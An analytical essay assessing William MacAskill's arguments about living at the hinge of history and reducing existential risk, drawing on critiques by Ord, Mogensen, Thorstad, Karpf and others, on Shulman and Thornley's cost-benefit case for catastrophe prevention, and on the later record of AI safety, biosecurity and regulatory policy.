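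It can be reasonable to believe something very improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has odds of one in $10^{68}$, yet anyone who deals the cards face up can believe what they see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, it is more likely that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the impression of living at the hinge of history is similar, because bad reasoning would explain it better than its being true. People who want action on extinction are biased towards believing it, and people also notice what is happening around them more easily than what will matter in a thousand years. He cites the Chinese statesman Li Si, who urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did go on to unify China, so Li Si was right that there was an opportunity, but he probably exaggerated how rare it was.

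MacAskill had tried out the argument in a 2019 blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He supposed that people living at the most influential time would certainly see signs of it, while people in one other century in a hundred would see equally convincing signs. Seeing the signs then multiplies the odds by 100, which raises a prior of one in 100,000 to only about one in 1,000. His own credence that we live at the most influential time was between 0.1 and 1 percent, which he called "very made-up and very unstable".

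### Two objections to the odds

In the comments under the post, Ord replied that MacAskill's conclusion depends mostly on the starting odds and that he had chosen the wrong ones. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, and an early occurrence rules out a later one, so early centuries deserve more weight. Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, by which an event that hasn't happened in $n$ periods has a chance of $1/(n+2)$ in the next. *Homo sapiens* has existed for some 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of about one in 2,000 for this century. But Ord prefers to measure history in lives, and roughly a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. That raises the chance to about 5 percent, or half that on the variant of the rule he favours.

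MacAskill answered that Ord's rule gives nonsense for superlatives. If exactly three people will ever live, the chances it gives them of being the most influential add up to three quarters, when they should add up to one. Ord said he would use the rule only for events that prevent later ones. He also conceded that it makes such an event likely to have happened already, which is awkward, since presumably none has. I think they were partly answering different questions, since Ord's rule estimates when a decisive event will come, while MacAskill asks who can do the most about it.

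The other objection comes from a formal reply to the chapter. *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022) points out that Parfit thought the present decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity does survive, in vast numbers. If we knew that version to be true, we would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction.

Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. If $N$ is the number of people still to count, in millions, the chance of being among the top million is the expected value of $1/N$, which can be very different from 1 divided by the expected value of $N$. If you hold one ticket in a raffle that is equally likely to have one ticket or ninety-nine, the expected number of tickets is fifty, but your chance of winning is just over 50 percent, not 2 percent, because half the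 time yours is the only ticket.

Extinction has the same effect. If there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, then

$$E\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right) \ge 0.1 \times \frac{1}{7{,}700} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-5}$$

That is at least ten trillion times MacAskill's one in a million trillion. Vasco Grilo, commenting on an online summary of Mogensen's paper, applied the same correction to centuries instead of people and got a prior of just under 1 percent that this century is the most important.

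The correction is right, but it helps the hinge claim less than the thirteen orders of magnitude suggest. One in 77,000 is still a small chance, and nearly all of it comes from futures in which we rank highly because nobody comes after us. Believers in the hinge need a good chance that our choices lead to a long future. MacAskill had added a note to his post in 2020 that restricts the argument to this case, in which ours is the most influential century and an enormous future follows. Mogensen does show that low starting odds give no reason to think extinction unlikely, but the raffle arithmetic doesn't settle whether people now can prevent it.

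### Whether later people will have more influence

MacAskill's second argument is inductive. A well-educated European in 1600 believed witches could summon storms and piles of straw produced mice. He had never heard of most threats to humanity's survival and could have done nothing about them, and his moral views would have led him to spend his money on causes we now deplore. MacAskill thinks such a person should have passed his resources on to us. Even in 1970 nobody knew about nuclear winter, and population ethics became a serious field only in the 1980s. If knowledge keeps improving, our descendants should be able to spend our money better than we can. MacAskill accepts that the improvement will slow eventually, and that each generation has less future left to influence.

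Mogensen mainly objects that nobody can tell which activities count as spending. MacAskill counts time used to recruit more altruists as investment, yet when he discusses 1600, he treats shaping lasting values through religious institutions as a possible case of high direct influence. If investment is defined as using resources now for the sake of distant benefits, which would be natural, then nearly everything a longtermist wants to do is investment, including preventing extinction, and there is no choice left to make between spending and investing.

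We also have to compare spending with investing at the same date. Suppose a pound spent directly did one unit of good in 1600 and does a hundred today, and a pound invested did the same amount of good as a pound spent at each date. Influence has risen a hundredfold, but that gives us no reason to save. Mogensen thinks MacAskill looks only at the rise in what direct spending can do. I find this the most damaging of his points, because MacAskill defined influentialness to settle the choice between spending and investing.

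Later altruists will know more, but earlier ones may already have taken the best opportunities. One commenter on the 2019 post noted that eradicating smallpox brought far higher returns than the global health projects available now that the field is more crowded, and that founding a field such as AI safety does more per person than enlarging it by 1 percent. It is also hard to judge from a rising trend whether a particular opportunity will last. For example, if AI systems fix the world's values in 2050, better moral philosophy in 2150 will come too late to change them.

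### If the danger never passes

A different challenge doesn't depend on how our time ranks against others. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, grants that the risk of existential catastrophe is very high, say 20 percent a century, and asks how much it is then worth to reduce it. In the simplest version, a model he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, each century that humanity survives has the same value $v$, and the risk of extinction is $r$ in every century. The expected value of the future is

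$$v\left[(1-r) + (1-r)^2 + \dots\right] = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At 20 percent this comes to just four centuries' worth. Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$. That prevents extinction with probability $fr$. If it does, humanity gets this century plus whatever it can expect afterwards, worth $v/r$ altogether. So the gain is

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

A 10 percent cut in extinction risk gains a tenth of a century's value whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent, because a more dangerous world offers more chances to prevent extinction but has less future to save. The gain is larger if later centuries are more valuable, though by less than one might hope. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, Thorstad finds that a 10 percent cut gains 4.5 centuries' worth of value at 20 percent risk and nearly 50,000 at 0.2 percent. The argument that reducing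 risk is enormously valuable is therefore stronger if the risk is low.

They can escape this result if the risk is high now and falls steeply later. If it is one in six this century and 0.01 percent a century ever after, humanity can expect almost 10,000 more centuries once it gets through this one. A 10 percent cut then gains

$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{6} \times 10{,}000 \approx 167 \text{ centuries}$$

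instead of 0.1. Both conditions matter, as the figures in Thorstad's later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, make clear. They give the value of a 10 percent cut this century, in centuries, if the risk is 20 percent a century while the danger lasts:

| Number of dangerous centuries | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
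| 5 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*High risk, low reward* compares this to a person who faces a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, survival is nearly hopeless, and the money is better spent on enjoying the time left.

### Will the risk fall?

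Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough, or soon enough. People who think the present is dangerous usually blame powerful technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how that would reduce the risk. If all countries united and governments began to care about everyone on Earth, the number of people at stake would rise less than sevenfold for China and India, which each contain more than 15 percent of the world's people. Even for the United States, with about 4 percent, it would rise only about twenty-five-fold, while the risk has to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

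Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a sensible society moves workers and research into safety. Under some assumptions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. But consumption causes the risk in this model, and Thorstad points out that the pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also requires societies to divide their resources optimally, and MacAskill's own account of why states neglect global dangers gives good reason to doubt that they will. Like MacAskill, Thorstad expects settling other planets to protect people mainly from natural risks, which Ord puts at only one in 10,000 a century.

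The biggest gap in Thorstad's case is AI. In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, he sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage every other risk. He reasonably says the question is too large for one paper, but AI accounts for well over half of Ord's total risk estimate. The danger from building the first superintelligence may also come only once. A civilization that gets through it with an aligned system needn't face it again every century, so a constant risk is a poor model of that danger. The single entity could itself be dangerous, though, because if it were strong enough to prevent every catastrophe, it would also be strong enough to lock in its values.

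Doubt about a steep fall also isn't enough to make the gain small. Give the one-century scenario above a 10 percent chance and constant risk the other 90. The expected gain from a 10 percent cut is then

$$0.1 \times 167 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \approx 17 \text{ centuries}$$

To bring it below one century, the chance of the steep fall would have to be about one in 200 or less. In 2022 Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", and in the later version he says it is "not well supported". Neither phrase expresses close to 99.5 percent confidence that the fall won't happen. Someone who accepts MacAskill's starting odds might reach that confidence, but Thorstad's objections to the arguments about wisdom, growth and space don't justify it.

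Even a tenth of a century's value is large by the standards of public policy. If existential catastrophe means extinction, cutting a one-in-six risk by 10 percent would save, in expectation, about 130 million of the people now alive. *High risk, low reward* allows that some measures may be worth their cost for the benefit to living people alone, and its models give no reason to oppose such measures.

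### Most influential, or just very influential

MacAskill never says in the essay that ours is the most influential time. In the opening that RealClearHistory excerpted, he calls humanity's ability to end itself the most profound development of the past hundred years, which compares it with other recent developments and not with anything in the far future. His proposals depend only on the weaker claim that the danger is large and governments can reduce it at a reasonable cost. A laboratory accident could kill everyone this century even if hundreds of other centuries were more influential.

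MacAskill anticipated this retreat and doesn't think it solves the problem. In the 2019 post, he argues that being in one of the ten most influential times is only ten times likelier than being in the very top one, so it remains hard to believe. That is true of the astronomical futures he discusses there, but the essay's future is only 700,000 years, or 7,000 centuries, so the starting odds that ours is among the top ten are one in 700. Evidence about eighty times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false would raise that to 10 percent. This is still demanding, but eighty is far less than ten million. Most of the difference comes from ranking periods instead of individuals, which suits an essay about what governments should do. MacAskill prefers to rank individuals because a crowded century is harder for any one person to influence.

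MacAskill has a stronger reason for keeping the two claims apart. If Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right that the first superintelligence will settle the whole future, the time of its arrival can't be merely very influential. So MacAskill says that anyone who rejects the strong claim must also reject their story. This affects the essay indirectly, because a reader who rejects the story should probably also lower Ord's estimate of the risk from AI, and with it his total of one in six. It also helps explain why MacAskill became readier to call the present special once he took an intelligence explosion more seriously.

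His remaining reason is that if a later time will be more influential, altruists should pass their resources on to it. That is useful advice for a foundation, but a government can't postpone its laboratory inspections for centuries. MacAskill also finds it plausible that altruists should put significant resources into what would be best if the hinge claim were true, whether they give it a 30 percent chance or a 0.1 percent chance.

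The weaker claim supports the proposals but not the thousand-to-one ratio, which requires the risk to drop within a few centuries. For that ratio to hold, our century must be one of a small number of dangerous ones, though it needn't be the most important of them. The media scholar David Karpf could also be right that ours is one fulcrum among many. In Thorstad's model with five dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01 percent per century, cutting the current century's risk by 10 percent is worth 82 centuries if we do it now and about 200 if people do it in the fifth, so our century would be the least influential of the five.

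## Objections to the essay's morality and politics, and the record of its proposals

Few of MacAskill's critics mention the Foreign Affairs essay. Karpf, writing in August 2022, includes it in a list of MacAskill's recent press and then argues against longtermism in general. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, by Read and a co-author, also mentions the magazine only in a list. The other critics reviewed *What We Owe the Future* or attacked longtermism as a movement. Some of their objections therefore do not apply to the essay, in which MacAskill asks governments for sewage monitoring and safer laboratories but never asks anyone to maximize the number of happy people.

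### Whether the missing trillions count

MacAskill imagines a hiker who leaves broken glass on a path, and Karpf replies that responsibility for the glass spreads over time. Karpf blames the hiker if a child cuts herself today, but if the glass lies there for a century, he blames the hiker only a little and also asks why the park service never cleaned the path. Each year more people have had the chance to act, so the duty passes "from me to us". He would discount the interests of future people at a rate that rises with their distance in time, and he compares them to the victims of the Black Death, whom nobody now mourns.

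Karpf is right about the glass, because later people can clean it up, just as people in 2400 can handle most of what could go wrong then. But no one would be left to repair an extinction, and people living after a lock-in couldn't undo it. Discounting the future in general is harder to defend. Even at a constant 1 percent a year, one death today would outweigh 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. The plague victims don't support his case either, since people today can do nothing for them, while someone in 1340 who could have kept the plague out of Europe would have had every reason to do it.

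The philosopher Kieran Setiya, in *The New Moral Mathematics*, says the book's argument rests on "contentious, counterintuitive claims" about creating people. According to City Journal, he finds it natural to think that killing 99 percent of humanity would be almost as bad as killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first disaster kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. If only those people count, extinction is about 1 percent worse. On MacAskill's view, extinction also means the loss of trillions of future lives, provided the survivors of the smaller disaster would have recovered. So nearly all of the difference depends on whether it is a loss when someone never comes into existence.

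*William MacAskill, What We Owe to the Future*, another review, sets out one of MacAskill's replies. Almost any policy changes who meets whom, and so who is born. A policy that improves the world of 2200 therefore brings different, happier people into existence. Most of us think such a policy makes the future better, so MacAskill concludes that adding happier lives must be good.

Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Suppose a policy means that Bob is born instead of Angela. It isn't worse for Angela, who never exists, and Plant doesn't think existing is better for Bob. Plant concludes that nobody can make the far future better for anyone in it. But this reasoning also implies, implausibly, that a government that buried nuclear waste carelessly would wrong nobody it poisoned in 300 years, as long as its decision had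 also changed who those people were. MacAskill's argument, however, doesn't show that extinction would be a loss. It supports preferring happier people to less happy ones when somebody will exist either way, but one can accept that and still see no loss in an empty future.

Public opinion on whether extinction is uniquely bad seems easy to change. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 percent of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when people were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

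A middle position, in a passage quoted by Long Now Boston, values "the continuation of the human story" rather than the number of lives, because people still have injustice and ignorance to overcome. On this view, extinction is far worse than a 99 percent loss, even without counting unborn descendants. This fits the essay's concern that the story "might end before it has truly begun". But it doesn't support the argument based on the ratio of a thousand future people to each living one, since a story can be complete without lasting 700,000 years.

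Read and his co-author attack the idea that more good lives make a better world. They imagine 100 people, each with a happiness of 100, for a total of 10,000. Doubling everyone's happiness gives 20,000, while adding 20,000 people with a happiness of 1 gives 30,000, so MacAskill should apparently prefer adding the people. But Plant explains that in the book's official view, an extra life is an improvement only if its happiness is above a low positive threshold. With a threshold of 2, adding those people would lower the total by 20,000. The objection still applies, though, because adding enough lives just above the threshold would still outweigh doubling everyone's happiness.

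### Neglect, war and who decides

Karpf also fears that a focus on extinction excuses neglect of any disaster that leaves survivors. He borrows an example from William Gibson's novels, in which droughts, crop failures and failing antibiotics slowly kill 80 percent of humanity. The population could recover within a century or two, so the deaths would hardly matter on a long enough view. Common Dreams (2021) had warned that thinking in terms of existential risk can shrink other problems "to almost nothing".

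Ord's estimates show how this happens. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 percent, but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1 percent. Nuclear war would rank near the top of a list of threats ordered by possible deaths, but existential risk alone puts it far below engineered pandemics. The essay's main proposals are less vulnerable to the complaint, because better protective equipment and early detection would also help against an ordinary pandemic. The complaint does fit the essay's treatment of climate change. MacAskill lists it among the threats and uses it as an example of failed cooperation, but he proposes nothing specific about it.

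In Scientific American's *‘Longtermism’ Movement Misses the Importance of War*, the science writer John Horgan argues that the movement worries too much about AI and too little about militarism. He concedes that the book covers war between great powers, but objects that it ignores war in general and the $2 trillion a year that states spend preparing for it. This objection fails against the essay's diagnosis. MacAskill spends much of two pages on great-power rivalry and quotes Braumoeller's view that a war deadlier than either world war is "not at all unlikely" in the reader's lifetime. He also complains that UN efforts to limit autonomous weapons have stalled.

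Horgan has a better case against the remedies. After warning of a third world war, MacAskill proposes almost nothing to prevent one except better early-warning systems. Shulman and Thornley's more direct proposals include taking American land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert, reviving the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and keeping AI out of nuclear command systems. Horgan and Karpf were much less perceptive about AI. Karpf thought there was a strong case that human-level AI was nowhere near, and Horgan dismissed MacAskill's fears as a response to hype. By the following August, after the release of GPT-4, Plant was calling such AI "a very present concern".

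In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) objects to the whole method of adding up wellbeing from a detached point of view. She argues that people who use it can't see injustice, because recognizing injustice requires knowing how particular institutions came to harm particular groups. She says they then look for remedies only within the economic system that produced the danger. Her main example is climate change, on which she thinks Ord and MacAskill discuss clean energy and emissions agreements but not the social change that serious action would need.

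This objection only partly applies to the essay. MacAskill blames the danger on the incentives that states face, which is a structural explanation, and he calls large economic and political transformations "necessary". But he barely mentions companies, and he says almost nothing about who owns the laboratories building AI. A different economic system isn't enough to make dangerous research safe, though, as the anthrax leak from a Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk showed.

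In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach raise a more practical worry about power. They ask how speculative a threat can be and still justify sacrifices now, who should make those sacrifices, and who decides. They imagine a billionaire whose technology harms people today and might one day kill everyone. He could pay to promote thinkers who talk about extinction, so that regulators overlook the present harms.

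A funder's motives don't show whether a danger is real, and some of MacAskill's ideas would cost such a billionaire money. Kaspersen and Wallach quote him suggesting that the UN might help regulate or slow down some kinds of AI. But people had more reason to ask about longtermism's donors after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Crary reports that MacAskill had advised its charitable fund, which had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, his main organization. The essay also has no good answer to who decides. Under its plan for clubs of states, a country outside the club would pay tariffs for failing to meet standards it had no part in writing.

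### The case that needs no future people

Shulman and Thornley would let citizens' preferences determine how much to sacrifice. American agencies already estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, and use those estimates to judge rules on roads and pollution. Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people.

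They start from Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - (0.90 \times 0.97 \times 0.95) \approx 17\%$$

Spread evenly, that is about 1.85 percent a decade. At least five in nine people would die, so the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

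They then price a package of precautions at less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of it would go on biodefence, including about $122 billion for a national system to monitor wastewater and waterways for new pathogens. Nuclear measures and AI safety would get up to $10 billion each. If the package cut the decade's risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, and discount the benefit at 7 percent a year for ten years:

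$$\frac{181{,}500 \times \$7 \text{ million}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$646 \text{ billion}$$

About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the benefits exceed the cost even if foreigners and future generations count for nothing. With less cautious assumptions, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

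The weak step is the estimate that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many versions of our world and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That is a guess, though the argument still holds if the reduction is somewhat smaller. To break even for living Americans alone, the package has to remove about 0.077 percentage points, or 4 percent of the decade's risk. If someone thinks AI poses no such danger, the remaining risk is about 0.8 percent a decade, and the package would have to remove nearly a tenth of it.

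The pandemic measures can also be justified by the damage Covid has already done, without estimating the risk of unprecedented disasters. Covid cost the United States about $16 trillion. Reducing the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion the measures would cost.

The argument from future generations has the opposite problem, because it justifies too much. Setiya calculates that if eight trillion people are still to come, a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction saves eight million lives in expectation. A strict maximizer should choose it over saving a million people today. No democratic government could sustain the policies this reasoning might require. Shulman and Thornley say these could include sealing people into underground colonies so that they could rebuild civilization,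 or cutting Social Security and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk.

Shulman and Thornley also think it would achieve little extra, because the most effective precautions already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and additional ones tend to overlap. In their illustration, safer research and early detection would each halve a 1 percent risk. Whichever comes first removes half a percentage point, and the other then removes only a quarter. Such overlap is plausible for measures that guard against the same pathogen, but less plausible for a refuge whose occupants could rebuild after everything else had failed. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build a refuge, because it would save very few of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would let voters buy refuges if they want them. If Americans were willing to give $5 each a year, that would provide $1.65 billion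 annually.

Their argument also includes a figure that Plant couldn't find in the book. He points out that MacAskill never says what makes something a "key priority". Philosophers, he notes, also matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives better, but nobody concludes that they are a key moral priority. Plant adds that people already have reason to care about the book's practical priorities, such as pandemics, war and AI. Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) quotes Robert Wright making a similar point, that people who pursued their short-term interests wisely would find the existential problems "manageable".

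Most of the essay's programme therefore does not depend on its premise about future people. Shulman and Thornley's package includes pathogen monitoring, protective equipment, AI safety research and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, all of which MacAskill also wants. The premise matters more to his aim of bringing the risk of catastrophe "to near zero". Cost-benefit analysis justifies precautions only until the next one costs more than it is worth to the people paying, which may well leave some risk of extinction. This method also conflicts with maximin, the rule MacAskill prefers for extreme risks, which ranks options only by their worst cases. Shulman and Thornley think governments have hardly tried applying ordinary cost-benefit analysis to such risks.

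Government also has few of the people Wright describes, who are skilled at pursuing short-term interests. Shulman and Thornley admit that hardly anyone benefits from campaigning for a safer world, even though almost everyone would benefit from living in one. They expect longtermists to do much of the campaigning, so the precautions may still depend on concern for future people.

### What became of the proposals

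MacAskill wanted AI safety research to grow tenfold. Shulman and Thornley propose a similar increase in spending on catastrophic AI risk, from what they estimate is under $100 million a year to up to $1 billion. The workforce had not grown nearly that much by 2025. The researcher Stephen McAleese, adding up staff at each organization, estimated that about 400 people worked full-time in AI safety and governance in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Spending is harder to track, because AI companies don't publish comparable figures and much of their safety work also improves their products. Governments began to spend more. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million in grants for AI safety research, and in 2023 Britain gave £100 million to a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute.

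ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 is a better explanation for this growth than the essay is. Lawfare credits the launch with alerting policymakers to AI's potential harms, and many policy proposals followed.

The Biological Weapons Convention has changed much less. Its members met for a review in Geneva in late 2022 and set up a working group whose subjects included verification, which they had not seriously negotiated since the United States rejected a draft agreement in 2001. They also added one post to the treaty's three-person support unit, whereas Ord had recommended a budget of $80 million a year. The working group ended its December 2024 session without agreement. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. The 2022 review was due regardless of MacAskill's essay, so the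 essay can't be credited with the working group.

Congress ordered more analysis of large-scale risks, as MacAskill had hoped. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires a detailed federal assessment of them, became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. Senators had introduced it in June, two months before the essay appeared.

The regulatory review was also under way before MacAskill wrote, as he says. It led to a new version of Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, in November 2023. Agencies were still to compare expected costs and benefits, not adopt maximin as a general rule, but the new version cut the standard discount rate to 2 percent, from the 3 and 7 percent used in the 2003 version. The lower rate would raise the benefit of Shulman and Thornley's package from $646 billion at 7 percent to about $1.04 trillion.

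Agencies began using the new guidance for proposed rules in March 2024. On 31 January 2025 Trump ordered the White House budget office to revoke it and restore the 2003 version. The package passes the test under either version, so the reversal matters more for more distant benefits. A dollar of benefit a century from now is worth about fourteen cents today at a discount rate of 2 percent, five cents at 3 percent and a tenth of a cent at 7 percent.
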